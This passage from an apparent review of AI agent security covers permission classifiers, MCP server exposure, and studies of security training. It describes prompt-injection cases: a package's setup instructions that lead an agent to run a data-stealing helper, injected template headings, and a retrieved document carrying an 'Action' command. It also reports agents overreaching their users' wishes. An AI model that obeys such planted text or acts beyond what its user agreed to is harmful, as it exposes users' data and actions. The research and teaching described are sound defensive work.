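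### Letting a model decide

Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents tend to offer one alternative to constant permission requests, letting a model review the actions. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. A classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user.

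Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers, but a clearly dangerous command is an easy case. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, partly because the classifier didn't check file edits.

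Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with automated review on. Attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all permission checks off, so the result is better evidence for the models' resistance than for the review's effectiveness. Willison (2026), in a blog post about the new default, accepted that automated review is better than constant requests but wanted independent confirmation of the injection results. He described an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the package's tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the helper steals data.

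How a system handles a warning matters as much as whether the reviewer notices the problem. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions and passed them to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Blocking every action the model flagged would have prevented all seven, but it would also have stopped three necessary actions.

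## Which defences appear in deployed systems

Researchers can study a system's defences by reading its code or sending it requests instead of asking its developers. Much of the resulting evidence concerns MCP, the standard for connecting language models to outside tools, because so much of the software that uses it is public. Cohere (2026) collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 public server listings in May 2026.

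A lot of this software is small or experimental, and a missing defence in such a project may not matter to anyone. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found about 132,000 active projects on GitHub that matched MCP terms and contained code. Three-quarters of them had fewer than three stars, fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 recorded changes.

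### How many applications ask before a tool runs

An MCP application, such as a chat program, runs the model and passes its tool calls to MCP servers. If a person is to approve a call, the application normally has to ask them, but MCP doesn't specify an approval step. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined how developers handle approval.

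The researchers ran 46 searches on GitHub, some for phrases such as "MCP client" and others for code fragments typical of applications. They discarded projects with fewer than ten stars and used a language model to separate applications from servers, documentation and unrelated projects. This left 1,723 applications. They then used a second model to check up to 20 relevant files from each application for three controls. When they checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of the model's labels were correct, excluding cases it had marked as unsure.

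| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| A log of connections, tool calls or errors | 90.8% |
| A setting that turns servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| A person must approve before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Neither a setting nor an approval step | 20.0% |

The most common combination was a log and a setting but no approval step, found in 40.0% of applications. NextChat, for example, passes the model's request straight to the tool and records that it did so. ChatMCP, by contrast, opens a dialog that the user has to answer before the request goes through. If Maria's assistant worked like NextChat, its log might help her find out later that it had forwarded her mail, but nobody would have had a chance to stop the forwarding.

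The 37.2% is a share of projects, so one with ten stars counts as much as one with thousands of users. It also includes applications such as 5ire, which lets people allow a tool permanently, as many Claude Code users do. On the other hand, about 31% of the sample was developers' testing tools and background components, which may have no user to ask. Some applications may also confine their tools to a sandbox, which the study did not check for. Commercial products may differ from open-source ones.

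### Servers that anyone can reach

For *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent researcher Padilla gathered addresses of possible MCP servers from eleven sources, including software registries and indexes of internet-facing machines, and tried to start an MCP session with each one. Four scans in July 2026 found 640 working servers. Padilla ran security tests on 414 of them, and 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard that lets people log in and grant a program limited access.

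That percentage is easy to misread because a server without OAuth can still require a password or key. Some did, although Padilla sometimes found access tokens that were predictable or empty. One scan also found that the tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credentials.

The method also over-represented open servers. The group of 640 excluded any server that refused to start a session without a login, and some servers that rejected later requests dropped out before the tests. If all 226 untested servers had used OAuth, the share without it would have been 59% (380 out of 640). The true share among all internet-facing servers could be lower still. Padilla cites an earlier scan of 7,973 servers in which a majority also lacked OAuth, so the problem is probably common, but 91.8% is a poor estimate of how common. Some servers also have little to protect, such as one that searches public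 documentation.

More worryingly, the 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running shell commands without credentials. Padilla identified these partly from their names and descriptions, so some may run in a sandbox where they can do little harm. An attacker wouldn't need prompt injection to use the others, because anyone who found the server could call them directly.

Many of the servers appear to have been experiments. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary previews, automated tests and developers' laptops going offline. But only nine of the 41 servers rated critical (22%) disappeared, compared with 43% of the rest. Padilla suspects that the critical servers support real work, though they could also be old experiments that somebody forgot to switch off.

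### Old flaws in new software

The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports, and one of the published cases was an SQL injection. A document search server pasted the search text into a database command, a mistake that parameterised queries prevent. The maintainer has released a patch.

In another case, a server called frootai inserted users' text into a template for the model's instructions. Padilla added a line of dashes and a heading for new system instructions, and the injected text appeared in the model's answers. The patch neutralises the punctuation that separates sections of the template. This resembles an old defence against SQL injection and should stop users from imitating the template's layout, but it can't stop the model from following an instruction written as an ordinary sentence. David C's warning would lead one to expect this kind of fix, though one patch is weak evidence of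 what its author believed.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers from the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub reports. About half were command injections, in which a server inserts outside text into a system command, allowing the text to add its own commands. Another nine let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. These kinds of flaws are older than language models, but an attacker can now sometimes trigger them by getting a model to fill in a tool's parameters.

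The 45 servers came partly from the national database, so the study doesn't show that 45% of servers have a known vulnerability. Shi and colleagues separately examined 1,856 tools from 100 popular server projects. Only 7.0% of the tool descriptions contained any security guidance, such as a restriction on use, and 65% covered only what the tool did.

Since the model reads these descriptions, the researchers tried adding warnings to them. Without a warning, 56.6% of prompts designed to exploit the vulnerabilities succeeded against GPT-4o. A warning about the tool's particular risks reduced this to 6.7%. A warning about the wrong vulnerability did almost as well, at 9.9%, while a correct but general one did worse, at 21.6%. The warnings may simply have made the model more cautious. The team measured only how often attacks succeeded, so the results don't show how many legitimate requests the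 model would have refused. Warnings are also instructions to the model, and Deep and colleagues found that defences that rely on instructions can fail in longer tests.

### What maintainers do when someone reports a flaw

Shi and colleagues also recorded how maintainers responded to the 53 vulnerabilities:

| Response | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Fixed as a high priority | 33 |
| Fixed as a low priority | 8 |
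| Answered, but not fixed | 9 |
| No response | 3 |

Maintainers fixed 41 of the 53 flaws in this group, so the paper's description of the response as generally slow and inadequate is too harsh here. Repairs took 37.3 days on average, but a few very slow ones could have raised that figure considerably. The repairs were also substantial, changing an average of about 204 lines of code across three or more files.

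Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. The paper also describes a disputed repair to Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. An attacker could make the server fetch pages from inside a private network. The maintainer added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check was minimal and could still be bypassed.

These figures may make maintainers look more responsive than they are. Public databases are more likely to contain flaws that somebody has investigated and acknowledged. Response times were also measured from the first public report, so they exclude any time a maintainer had after a private warning. Padilla's early impressions were more mixed. Some maintainers fixed a problem within 24 hours, while others didn't reply for weeks. Some had abandoned projects that were still running on the internet. Many were individuals with no security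 contact or procedure for handling reports.

### More tools that can do damage

A missing approval step matters more when an agent can change things as well as read them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by editing files or sending email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or computer.

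"Usage" means downloads of the packages containing the tools, and Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers. A download may only reflect a developer trying something out. The starting figure also comes from the month Anthropic released MCP, when there was little to download. The direction of the change is still believable. Most of the tools that take actions were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, and a smaller but growing number were for financial transactions.

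Stein also cites a survey of people who deploy agents, in which 68% restricted what their agents could do alone, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. That share is higher than the 37.2% of applications with an approval step, but a step limit isn't necessarily safer, because it doesn't distinguish harmless steps from harmful ones. A ten-step limit wouldn't stop Maria's assistant from reading the bake-sale message and forwarding her mail, which takes only two steps.

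*SkillScope* (2026) measured whether agents' add-ons do more than their tasks require. It examined 68,312 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that an agent uses to do a particular job. An automated analysis confirmed excessive privileges in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. About 45% of those gathered more than the task needed, which the paper calls over-collection. The analysis didn't confirm excessive privileges in the other 90% of skills, though the paper describes the problem as widespread.

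### Defences that are hard to count

Guardrails are harder to measure from outside. A model provider can run a filter on its own servers, so the filter won't appear in the code of an application that uses the model. A tester who gets a refusal can't always tell whether it came from a filter or from the model's training.

Companies also rarely publish their system prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) therefore examines 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors, looking for text meant to defend against injection, among other things. Such a collection leaves out vendors that kept their prompts secret, and reconstructions may contain mistakes. Even an accurate copy shows only what the developer told the model, not what the surrounding software allows it to do.

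### What a company can buy

A company that lacks the skills to protect its AI could hire a security firm. The UK government department DSIT commissioned a survey of these firms and published it as *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Fifty AI security providers took part between November 2025 and January 2026. An earlier study had put the market at 111 firms.

The service firms named most often was penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's system. For AI, this can include red teaming the model. Buyers have less choice of services for protecting a system in use. No service for deployment, maintenance or retirement came up more than a handful of times, and many firms described their methods as custom-made or experimental. Smaller providers typically offered only one or two AI services. It is therefore easier for a buyer to find someone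 to show that an assistant will obey a stranger's email than to find a standard service for limiting what the assistant can do as a result. The client's own developers may have to remove the assistant's tool for sending messages.

Cost may be a significant barrier for smaller organisations, although DSIT concludes that this is unlikely. DSIT reports providers' estimates that 37% of their AI security services cost the client at least £50,000 a year and 35% are free, but the free services may not be the ones a small company needs.

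Providers whose clients showed little interest most often said that those clients didn't prioritise security, underestimated the chance or impact of a breach, or thought their existing measures were enough. The last two reasons suggest misunderstanding. However, these answers come from a small number of companies that would like to sell more. A client who declines a £50,000 test may have judged the risk correctly. When asked what would encourage them to offer more AI security services, 71% of providers chose a large increase in demand and 51% chose legislation.

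### Does misunderstanding explain what is missing?

A project's code can show that a defence is missing, but it seldom shows why. The freelancers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed faced obstacles at every stage, from never hearing of an attack to having no time to prevent it. Several explanations for a missing defence can be true of the same project, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
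|---|---|
| The developer doesn't understand the danger | After learning of one flaw, the developer also repairs similar flaws that nobody reported |
| The defence takes too much work or slows users down | The developer can describe the danger, and adds the defence once it becomes easier |
| Responsibility is unclear | The developer can describe the danger but expects someone else to deal with it |
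| No suitable tool exists | Defences spread when a tool appears, even without training |
| The system is only a prototype | Defences appear as the project gains users or private data |

Developers don't need a special tool to add an approval step, since ChatMCP's takes only a few lines of code. About two-thirds of the applications without this step had a setting for turning servers or tools off. This suggests that most of their developers had given control some thought, although some may have added the setting for convenience.

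Concern about speed is a more likely reason. It made some of the agent builders whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed reluctant to add safeguards. Developers may also know that users tire of frequent requests. Unclear responsibility may also contribute, because a server's author can assume that the application will ask, while the application's author assumes that the user has checked the server.

Researchers could test these explanations by comparing applications whose tools can send, spend or delete with applications that only read public information. If developers understand the danger and weigh it against speed, the first group should ask for approval much more often. If both groups ask equally often, developers are probably copying a pattern or not thinking about the risk. Majeed and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could start with those 1,723 applications.

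Padilla blames missing authentication on default settings more than on negligence. MCP servers originally ran on the user's own computer, where the operating system controlled access, and web connections came later. According to Padilla, the standard quick-start setup still produces a web server without authentication. Even a developer who understands authentication could follow the instructions and publish an open server.

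Many of the servers that vanished within three days were probably prototypes, but that explanation is less convincing for the critical ones that stayed. Researchers could ask their owners whether they knew that strangers could run commands. Turning authentication on by default, as Padilla proposes, would also provide a test. Developers who had deliberately chosen an open server would turn authentication off again, while those who had never considered the matter would probably leave it on.

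For a time, developers lacked dedicated tools for checking MCP servers before using them, as Huang, Huang and Milani Fard noted in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026). The three researchers built a tool that can analyse a server's code or monitor the server as it runs. They tested it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Analysing the code revealed risky capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, while monitoring the servers as they ran flagged all nine. But five servers with different flaws received the same score, and the test included no safe servers, so it doesn't show whether the tool can distinguish safe servers from vulnerable ones. Padilla has since released another free testing tool. If missing tools were the main obstacle, authentication and tighter privileges should become more common as tools improve.

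Command injection is the hardest case to interpret. Programmers have long known how to prevent it, so a server that allows it wasn't necessarily written by someone who misunderstands language models. But a misunderstanding could contribute if the developer thinks of a tool call as coming from the user's own assistant and sees no reason to distrust it, as in Maria's mail application. Comparing the server with the same developer's other software would help. A developer who checks input carefully in a web form but not in an MCP tool probably trusts the model too much.

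The maintainers' 33 high-priority repairs give some support to ignorance as a cause, because we would expect people who cared about a flaw but hadn't known of it to fix it promptly once told. Ignorance can't explain why nine other flaws remained after the maintainers had answered the reports. Even the 33 repairs are ambiguous, because a report usually also identifies the faulty code, and a public report puts the maintainer's reputation at stake. A busy maintainer who already understood command injection might therefore respond the same way as one who had just learned of it.

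An experiment could help show whether maintainers leave flaws unfixed because they lack knowledge or because they lack time. Researchers who find the same kind of flaw in several hundred projects could send some maintainers, chosen at random, an explanation of the attack and send others a finished patch with little explanation. If the explanation led to nearly as many repairs as the patch, lack of knowledge was probably the main obstacle. If only the patch worked, the obstacle was more likely time. Researchers could check each project a few months later to see who had also fixed flaws that the message didn't mention. For safety, every maintainer would eventually have to receive both the explanation and the patch.

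The developer's understanding may also matter less now. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. When a coding agent writes the server, the agent may also determine whether users must log in, and a developer who doesn't check will publish the server with that setting.

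## Courses and exercises on AI security and what they measured

In an article on prompt injection from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says a key first step is to make sure developers who build on language models know about this class of vulnerability. He notes that many courses on building AI systems cover it, but not all. He also wants security teams and the people responsible for the risk to understand that no product will remove it completely, so they have to manage what remains through how they design, build and run the system.

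This is sensible advice, but he cites no evidence that people who take such courses go on to build safer systems. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do, because developers who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely than others to approve an agent's actions without close review.

### Five things a course could change

Suppose the developer of Maria's mail assistant takes a course on prompt injection. Researchers could look for an effect on any of five rungs of a ladder:

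1. Interest: the developer says the course was useful, or feels more confident.
2. Knowledge on a test: the developer can explain why the bake-sale message works and predict what it could still do after a change to the assistant.
3. Performance on a task: given a practice assistant with the same weakness, the developer restricts the sending tool.
4. Behaviour at work: months later, the developer does the same in a real product.
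5. Security of the deployed system: attacks on that product succeed less often.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A developer might pass the test but have no time to change the product, or might make a change that an attacker can get around.

### Two poisoning challenges at Carnegie Mellon

After their survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues tested two capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts" and paid each student $50 for an hour. Eleven were master's students, and 14 had used CTF platforms before. Nine said that such platforms had taught them about attacks on websites, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way.

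Both challenges involved a fictional bakery whose software keeps retraining itself on what users type. In the first, students typed in sentences until the model could classify six test sentences with at least 80% confidence. This shows how users' text becomes training data, but it isn't an attack, because the students were training the model properly. The second challenge was a poisoning attack in which students had to feed misleading text to the bakery's chatbot until it misclassified requests for the best-selling cookie.

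The students had 15 minutes for each challenge. Twelve solved the first and none solved the second, so nobody completed the attack the exercise was meant to teach. About half said 15 minutes was too short for the second challenge.

Before and after the challenges, the students rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale.

| Statement | Change afterwards |
|---|---|
| Machine learning is interesting and I would like to learn more | None |
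| Capture-the-flag exercises are good for learning security | Slightly less agreement |
| They are good for learning other subjects, such as machine learning | More agreement |
| Machine learning and security are not correlated | More disagreement |

These are opinions about the subject and the teaching method. The study had no control group, knowledge test or follow-up. The questionnaire included a question on whether the challenges had improved students' knowledge of adversarial machine learning, but the paper does not include the results. Students who have just spent an hour on the security of machine learning can also guess which answers the researchers hope for.

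Kakkad and colleagues also report a link between students' field of study and their liking for this kind of exercise, with a p-value of 0.006. They stopped halfway through Fisher's exact test, as they had in the professional survey, and made an arithmetic mistake as well. Nine students liked the exercises, two did not and four were neutral, and there are 75,075 ways to distribute those answers among 15 people. Of these, 5,537 produce a split at least as unlikely as the one observed:

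5,537 / 75,075 ≈ 0.07

The link is therefore not statistically significant.

### What students reported after other classes

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a class exercise at the University of Washington Tacoma on add-on skills for agents. Students examined three skills and decided whether to approve each one, require changes or reject it. They then ran a security scanner and reconsidered their decisions.

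The code in all three skills was harmless, but the danger was in the instructions and settings. One skill told the agent to save assignment reminders in the skill's own instruction file, where they could influence later sessions. Another let the agent treat follow-up actions as already approved, and the third kept the agent running after the user had stopped work.

Students tended to judge a skill safe once they found nothing wrong with its code. One student wrote afterwards that the code "can be completely harmless while the skill instructions define dangerous behavior". Most participants in Song and colleagues' study of tool choice had also looked for danger in the code.

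Of the 22 students in the two courses, 11 answered surveys before and after. Their average confidence that they could apply an audit workflow to a skill rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5. Wen and colleagues treat this as self-reported confidence, not measured learning. The researchers could have measured performance from the students' worksheets, which recorded their decisions before and after using the scanner, but they didn't collect them. A repeat of the exercise should also include some safe skills, because all three examples contained a danger and a student who had become suspicious of everything would have done well.

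A larger study at Virginia Tech, *Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Donekal Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing knowledge. It analysed how 244 students answered an open question about security concerns around language models at the start and end of a computer science course that included lessons on the models' risks. Prompt injection was among the new topics in the later answers.

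This is better evidence than self-rated confidence, because students had to think of the threat themselves. But a lecture had covered prompt injection by name, and a student can remember the name without being able to explain the attack. There was also no comparison group, so some students may have picked up the term elsewhere during the semester.

Two other exercises relied on what participants said about themselves. In *Cracking Aegis* (2025), 22 people played an attacker trying to extract private information from a character run by a language model, and they reported being more careful with their own data afterwards. *Supporting Students Navigating LLM Generated Insecure Code* describes classes in which 61 students used a coding assistant that the researchers had set up to produce insecure code. The classes showed that students were vulnerable to this code, and a later survey of 21 found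 more scepticism about what models write, though this does not show that the sceptical students would catch the next flaw.

Companies also sell training. SecureFlag's *Practical Training for 2025 OWASP LLM Risks* (2025) advertises practical training on OWASP's list, and the training site Pluralsight offers Johnson-Lynn's 67-minute course *LLM Prompt Injection*. To judge whether these courses work, a buyer would need results from people who had taken them.

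### Two studies that examined developers' code

*A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) measured how twelve developers performed on a realistic task, building features for a user-management system with help from a language model. The developers then received security training and built a second set of features, starting again from the same empty project. Half began with one set of tasks and half with the other, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain any change in performance after the training.

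Two of the researchers reviewed all the code and confirmed 162 weaknesses in the work done before training and 111 in the work done after it. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. However, no group repeated the work without training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The package also included a structure for writing prompts that state security requirements, and developers who followed it could have got better code from the model without understanding much more themselves.

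The training covered ordinary flaws in web applications, such as missing access checks, so the result is little evidence of whether developers can learn to defend a model against hostile text. But it shows that researchers can judge a short course by the software people write afterwards.

A warning alone may be less effective than a course. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers Security Behavior* describes an experiment in which 76 freelance developers were given a password-storage task, most of them with an assistant that recommended an insecure method. Of those notified that the recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak implementation.

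### What players of attack games learn

Public games have reached far more people than any of these classes, and one game, Tensor Trust, recorded what players did after an attack. Each player protects an imaginary bank account by writing instructions for a language model. Attackers submit text, which the game inserts between the defender's instructions, and win money if the model replies exactly "access granted". Players can read every attack made on their account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attack records from eight months of play in 2023 and 2024.

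Players learned attacks from each other quickly. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Players reused only 1.0% of near misses, in which the model began its reply with "access granted" but added more words, so the game counted the attack as a failure.

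Players also learned about defence. They returned within a week after only 27% of successful break-ins against them, but 78% of those who returned had changed their defence by then. Chen and colleagues found that after a player changed their defence, the success rate of later attacks of the same kind fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against others (95% confidence interval about 13 to 36 points).

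This is evidence of improved performance, but only inside the game. It comes from 203 break-ins against 123 players, who were much more active than most. The repairs were also far from complete, even though players could read the text that had got through in full and test it against their new defence. Across all the break-ins that led to a change, that exact text still succeeded in 36% of later attempts, compared with 86% before the change.

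In 91% of repairs, players rewrote their instructions to the model. In most of the others, they switched to a different model. They could do little else, because an account has no tools to remove and no outside software to check the reply. The game therefore gives people practice in wording a system prompt, which Deep and colleagues found to be a weak defence in long tests.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes an event with separate defence and attack phases. Defending teams had to protect a secret in the model's prompt. They could write instructions, a filter in ordinary code, and a second filter for the model's answers, and they could test several versions before choosing one. This is closer to a developer's work than writing instructions alone, because developers can use code outside the model to enforce a rule.

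### Could breaking a toy chatbot leave the wrong idea?

In the game Gandalf, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 of the players' attacks with their paper *Gandalf the Red* and used the data to compare defences. The paper mostly analyses software and doesn't test what players learned. The researchers, who work for the security company Lakera, studied only direct attacks, for simplicity.

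Players of Gandalf can learn that a model may reveal a secret even after its developer has told it not to. Someone who has gotten a model to do this will probably be less willing to put a password in a system prompt. But the game differs from Maria's case, where the person typing is the victim rather than the attacker, and the harm is an email to the wrong person rather than a word in the chatbot's answer.

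Players might therefore conclude that an assistant is safe if only trusted people can log in to it. One engineer in the SOC interviews thought something similar about private models, but nobody asked whether he had played such games. No study described here tested whether games cause this misunderstanding. Researchers could easily test this by telling people that only Maria can log in to her assistant, asking who could attack it, and comparing the answers of people who had just played a password game with those of people who had not.

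Indirect attacks are not too difficult to teach. Participants in the Gray Swan competition controlled part of what an agent read, and a Portland State University course described in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) includes a similar exercise. Students get an agent with two tools, one for searching a set of documents and one for running commands on a computer. The agent works through a written script in which the word "Action" introduces the next tool to use.

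1. The user asks an innocent question about Bulbasaur, a Pokémon character.
2. The agent searches the documents and finds one about Bulbasaur, in which an attacker has added a line beginning with "Action" and a command.
3. The software copies the document into the agent's script.
4. The model treats the added line as its own next step, and the software runs the command.

The user has done nothing wrong, and the exercise is no longer about the password. Students can also see that the attack works because the system was designed without checks on the retrieved text or limits on the commands.

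Another exercise in the same course teaches students to defend a database by restricting what an agent can do with it. They begin with an agent that can run any command, including one that deletes the table of users. They then use a version that can run only one fixed query and accepts only letters and digits as a username. An attacker can no longer delete anything, however persuasive the prompt. The new version would still look up anyone's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for whoever asked, so students could then discuss who should be allowed to use the tool.

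Feng and Baker-Robinson taught the course twice in 2024 and published the materials, but their paper reports no learning results. *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models* describes another platform that combines attacks with guided defences. Judging from their content rather than measured results, exercises like these seem to suit developers better than password games do.

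### How high the evidence reaches

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakkad and colleagues | 15 students | Opinions about machine learning and the exercises | Interest |
| *Cracking Aegis* | 22 players | Self-reported caution | Interest |
| *Supporting Students Navigating LLM Generated Insecure Code* | 61 students, 21 in the survey | Scepticism after the class | Interest |
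| Wen and colleagues | 11 students | Confidence and written reflections | Interest |
| Nizamani and colleagues | 244 students | Threats named in answer to an open question | Knowledge (recall only) |
| Chen and colleagues | Players of Tensor Trust | Attacks and defences in the game | Task |
| Kharma and colleagues | 12 developers | Ordinary weaknesses in their code | Task |
| *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers Security Behavior* | 76 freelance developers | Whether they accepted insecure advice | Task |

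A search of work published up to December 2026 found no study that measured how teaching about attacks on language models affected behaviour at work or the security of a deployed system. It also found no randomised trial that tested whether such teaching improved knowledge or skill. The search may have missed some studies, and companies may have unpublished results. An employer who buys a course is therefore relying on its content and reputation, though the lack of evidence doesn't show that the courses fail.

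### A trial that would reach the top two rungs

Studies of other kinds of AI teaching already use some useful methods. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 58 students to either a 45-minute lesson on writing prompts or an ordinary programming lesson of the same length. Both groups solved problems before and after the lesson. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes an evaluation of a short lesson on using AI to learn. The researchers tested students again about six weeks later, in the final examination, with a question on a topic the course had not covered.

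A trial of AI security training could follow teams that maintain agents with access to private data or to tools that change things. It should assign whole teams at random, because colleagues share code and advice. Half the teams would take a course on designing agents that read untrusted text. The other half would take an equally long course on ordinary secure programming and could take the AI course after the trial.

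Lack of time could hide the effect of a good course, so the trial could also randomly choose half the teams in each group to receive two paid days to improve their agents. If those two days helped as much as the course, lack of knowledge was probably not the main obstacle.

Six weeks after the course, participants would take a test about an unfamiliar agent and repair a practice agent. Some of the examples should already be safe, to identify participants who restrict everything. The researchers would also need to decide how much help from AI to allow. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), models can solve a growing share of capture-the-flag challenges with little human input, so a finished exercise may be weak evidence of the participant's own skill. One solution is to prohibit AI in the knowledge test but allow it in the repair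 task, since developers use it at work.

After six months, reviewers who didn't know which course each team had taken would inspect the real products. They would record which tools each agent had, whether it could reach private data while reading a stranger's text, and which actions needed approval. They could also check whether the team logged failed tool calls, which David C recommends watching because attackers usually need several attempts. Knowing about the inspection in advance might make teams more careful, but this would apply to both groups.

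For the highest level, professional testers would attack a copy of each product with the same settings and invented data. They would get the same number of attempts against every product and could adapt their attacks as they went. They would also check that each product can still do normal tasks, because a team can restrict an agent so heavily that it is secure but no longer useful.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the testers can make 60% of the products in the comparison group take a harmful action, and the AI course reduces this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams needed in each group is:

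(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

That is nearly 190 teams in total, before allowing for dropouts. If the course reduced the figure to 30%, about 40 teams in each group would be enough. Testing whether the course works only for teams that also get the two days would take many more teams.

A smaller trial could inspect real products but skip attacking them, which would cost less. It would show whether developers had changed their designs, but not whether the changes stopped attackers. If trained teams did well on the practice agent but left their own products unchanged, more lessons probably would not help, and their employers should look at deadlines and at who has the authority to remove a feature.

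## Training, instructions and defaults in ordinary software security

Studies of AI security training have mostly measured opinions or performance in an exercise. In ordinary software security, researchers have hired developers to write code that the developers thought a real company would use, and have tested thousands of hospital staff with fake phishing emails at work. None of these studies involved prompt injection, but they show what people did after being trained, asked for security or given a safer tool.

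There is less research on courses for developers. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, report finding no studies of how training in secure coding affects the security of software. Kharma and colleagues' study of twelve developers is a partial exception, but it had no untrained comparison group.

### Asking developers to store passwords safely

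A website should not store passwords as its users typed them, because a thief who copied the database could then log in as anyone. The usual solution is to store only a hash of each password, which nobody can feasibly reverse. At each login, the site hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A good method also adds a salt, random text that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. Free software libraries let developers do all of this in a few lines of code.

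*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) tested 20 computer science students, and a follow-up added 20 more. Each had to program the registration page of a university social network. The researchers asked half of them to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about programming interfaces. None of the 20 who weren't asked for security stored passwords securely, though *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that two tried. Of the 20 who were asked, 12 stored them with at least some security. Fifteen of the 28 students without a secure solution said they would have done better for a real employer.

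Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested that excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). Posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer, they hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a sports photo-sharing site. They excluded one freelancer from the analysis who suspected it was a study.

| First submission | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
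| Used any kind of hashing | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Scored at least 6 out of 7 for security | 5 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

The claim that freelancers are more than three times as likely to submit a secure solution when asked for one comes from the first row. That row counts any hashing as secure, including MD5, an outdated method that five of the 13 used without a salt. The second row uses a score that the researchers treat as the industry standard, and the difference there could easily be due to chance. Asking for security clearly led more freelancers to do something about it, but the evidence that it led them to do it well is weaker.

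The effect also appears among company developers. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports that 36 of them did better overall than the students and freelancers, but that they too submitted more secure solutions when asked. The deception turned out to matter little. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that freelancers behaved similarly when the team repeated the experiment and told them it was a study.

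### What the developers who failed believed

Many freelancers thought security was the client's responsibility. Ten said the task description should have mentioned security, including three whose description did. One wrote, "I cannot find it in requirements."

Others tried to protect the passwords but misunderstood how. Eight used Base64, which encodes data in ordinary characters and which anyone can reverse without a key. One of them explained that he had "encrypted it so the clear password is not visible", mistaking encoding for encryption. Six used encryption that a key can reverse, and almost all of them built the key from the website's name. Another thought MD5 made passwords "almost impossible to compromise".

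When freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely. Of the 18 who received this request, 12 then used hashing, but some misconceptions remained, as three used reversible encryption and three used Base64. The median time for the change was about three hours, so most of them could have done it at the start.

### The same task with AI assistants

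In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 80 freelancers between February and June 2024. All of them could use an AI assistant, and the researchers told half of them to use one.

| Instruction | Submitted plain text at first | Mean security score at first (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 |
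| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 |

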